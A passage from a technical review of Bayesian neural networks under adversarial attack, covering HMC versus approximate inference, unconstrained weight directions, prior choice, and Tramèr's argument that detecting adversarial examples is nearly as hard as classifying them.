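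The evidence for deeper networks is less clear. Foong and colleagues prove that with two hidden layers both approximations can represent any continuous pattern of means and variances, but training often failed to find a good one. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) gives a more encouraging example, a mean-field network with three hidden layers that does become uncertain in the gap, though less so than HMC.

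These results concern regression on simple data. An attacked digit may or may not lie in a gap between clusters, and the theorems don't cover how a deep classifier behaves at a distance of 0.3 from a real image. The explanation can still be tested, because it implies that HMC should resist attacks better than methods that need less computation.

If poor approximation explained the failure, HMC should withstand attacks better than the approximate methods. PGD made HMC mislabel inputs as completely as it did the approximate methods in Feng and colleagues' benchmark, but HMC kept some ability to detect attacks on MNIST that the approximate methods lost. Poor approximation therefore seems to cause poor detection but not wrong labels, although HMC's smaller training set may explain part of its advantage in detection.

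Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that methods which explore several separate peaks of the posterior consistently give the best uncertainty estimates. This agrees with the table above for unfamiliar or distorted images, where the ensemble did best at the upper quartile. It may not hold against an attacker who can target all the peaks together.

More accurate inference can make predictions worse. Mitros and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Wenzel and colleagues in which careful posterior sampling consistently gave worse predictions than single networks. If the exact posterior predicts poorly, the cause must be the prior, the likelihood or the data that determine it.

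### Directions that the data never constrain

Border pixels in MNIST are black in every training image, so the first-layer weights attached to them always multiply zero and the training data don't constrain their values. Izmailov and colleagues show that this is one case of a general problem.

Take a hidden unit with weight vector $w$ and no bias, and split $w$ into a part $w_\parallel$ within the space that the training inputs span and a part $w_\perp$ perpendicular to all of them. For every training input, $w_\perp \cdot x = 0$, so the likelihood depends only on $w_\parallel$. A Gaussian prior with equal variances treats the two parts as independent. Bayes' rule then gives

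$$p(w_\parallel, w_\perp \mid D) \;\propto\; p(D \mid w_\parallel)\,p(w_\parallel)\,p(w_\perp) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p(w_\perp \mid D) = p(w_\perp) .$$

In those directions the posterior equals the prior, so each sampled network has random weights there. Training with weight decay instead moves the weights toward the peak of the same posterior, where $w_\perp = 0$, so the trained network ignores any change in those directions. Without the penalty, these weights would stay at their random starting values. Izmailov and colleagues prove the result for inputs that satisfy any fixed linear relation, and extend it to convolutional layers.

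This is compatible with the finding by Bortolussi and colleagues that random slopes perpendicular to the data cancel in the average, which they took as a reason to expect robustness. The slopes cancel close to the data, but the average drifts further away. Suppose a ReLU unit receives an input of 1 on a clean digit and is also connected to 100 dead pixels, whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.1. Brightening all of these pixels by $b$ adds a random amount with standard deviation $0.1 \times b \times \sqrt{100} = b$ to the unit's input. At $b = 0.1$, the unit's output averaged over posterior samples is still 1.00. It rises to 1.08 at $b = 1$ and 1.76 at $b = 3$, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero but leaves positive ones unchanged.

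As the explanation predicts, noise harms a network sampled with HMC more than an ordinary one. On MNIST, the HMC network performed much worse with noise along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least, while a network trained with a penalty was hardly affected. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation. With one choice of prior, an HMC-sampled convolutional network fell to chance accuracy on digits with added fog or brightness, while an ensemble of ordinary networks stayed above 90%. Dropout and SWAG avoid most of this harm because they stay close to a single network trained with a penalty.

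Changing the prior helps, as it should if the explanation is correct. Izmailov and colleagues gave the first layer a prior with covariance $\alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training inputs and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, not the attack budget. This prior gives the weights a variance of only $\epsilon$ in directions where the training inputs don't vary. It improved robustness to most distortions, but the Bayesian average still did worse than the single network on some, such as changed contrast.

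None of this explains the failure under PGD. A network trained to the optimum with weight decay ignores the unconstrained directions completely, yet PGD defeats ordinary networks as thoroughly as it defeats HMC. The attack must therefore use directions in which the training data do vary, which supports the fragile-features explanation. Izmailov and colleagues also note that adversarial changes are generally much smaller than the shifts they study.

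The prior can be wrong in other ways. Foong and colleagues calculate that a standard normal prior on every weight, a common choice, gives a network with four hidden layers of 50 units a typical output of about 1,000 at the origin. If that output were a logit, networks sampled from the prior would typically assign nearly all probability to one class before seeing any data. Bekasov and Murray knew the form of the answer for the concentric spheres problem, and there a suitable prior was enough to keep the worst prediction they found on the correct side of 50%.

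The model may also be wrong in a more basic way. If the prior and likelihood are correct and the posterior is exact, the model's probabilities are right on average, even for inputs chosen by someone who has studied the network, as long as that person has no relevant information that the network lacks. Feng and colleagues' adaptive attack comes close to meeting this condition because it uses the network's own prediction in place of the true label. Yet an HMC network's predictions were still more certain overall for attacked clothing images than for clean ones. Unless the sampling was at fault, the prior or likelihood must have been wrong.

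The likelihood may explain the failure, because it assumes that the label depends only on the image the network receives. But an attacked image keeps the label of the original, which the network never receives. In the two-feature example, natural inputs at (0.8, −0.1) belong to the other class 99.8% of the time. That figure is wrong for an attacked input only because an attacker put the input there, and the model doesn't account for attackers. Weight decay and Bayesian averaging use the same likelihood, so this explanation applies equally to both.

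### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Could a better prior or better sampling at least produce reliable low confidence on attacked inputs? Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a reason to doubt that this is an easier goal than getting the labels right. He counts a detector as robust on an input if it classifies the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every version within distance $\varepsilon$. Any such detector can serve as a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ and never rejects anything:

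1. Run the detector on the possibly altered input. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within $\varepsilon/2$ for an input that it accepts, and use the label of that one.
3. If there is none, guess.

Suppose an attacker moves a clean input $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to $\hat x$. The search always finds an input the detector accepts, because the detector accepts $x$ itself, which is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$. Any input the search finds is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$, and so within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, where the detector never accepts a wrong label. The same argument is used in coding theory to show that a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

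Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ becomes a detector at $\varepsilon$ if it rejects every input that has a differently labelled neighbour within $\varepsilon/2$, although this lowers its accuracy on clean inputs.

Tramèr used the result to check published detectors. For 12 of the 14 he examined, the reported performance implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. One detector's reported performance was equivalent to 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean distance of 2.9, while the best classifier reached only 30% at half that distance. The results for Feinman and colleagues' detector, which combined dropout uncertainty with density, implied at least 43% accuracy, compared with 36% for the best classifier. Most of these papers had tested only fixed attacks. Results for certified methods, which a weak attack can't inflate, fit the theory closely. A certified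 detector achieved 37% at 8/255, close to the 39% that a certified classifier achieved at half that distance, 4/255.

A confidence threshold acts as a detector, so the result applies to weight decay, dropout, HMC and any other method used to reject uncertain inputs. Suppose a Bayesian network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images classified 90% of them correctly with high confidence, and had low confidence in every wrong answer an attacker could produce within 8/255. Adding a search over nearby inputs would turn it into a classifier with 90% accuracy against attacks within 4/255. The best adversarially trained network in Tramèr's comparison reached 79%.

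This doesn't prove that such a Bayesian network is impossible, because the search in the second step is far too slow to run in practice, and unlimited computing time might make robust classification easier. Tramèr doubts that it would, since adversarial training already fits its attacked CIFAR-10 training images perfectly and seems to be limited by data rather than computation. The result also applies only to error rates at a fixed threshold, which can't be read from an AUC or an average over thresholds, so it neither confirms nor rules out the modest detection ability that HMC kept on MNIST. Robust classifiers already exist for MNIST, including one with 94% accuracy at a budget of 0.25, so even a very good detector at 0.5 would not be surprising.
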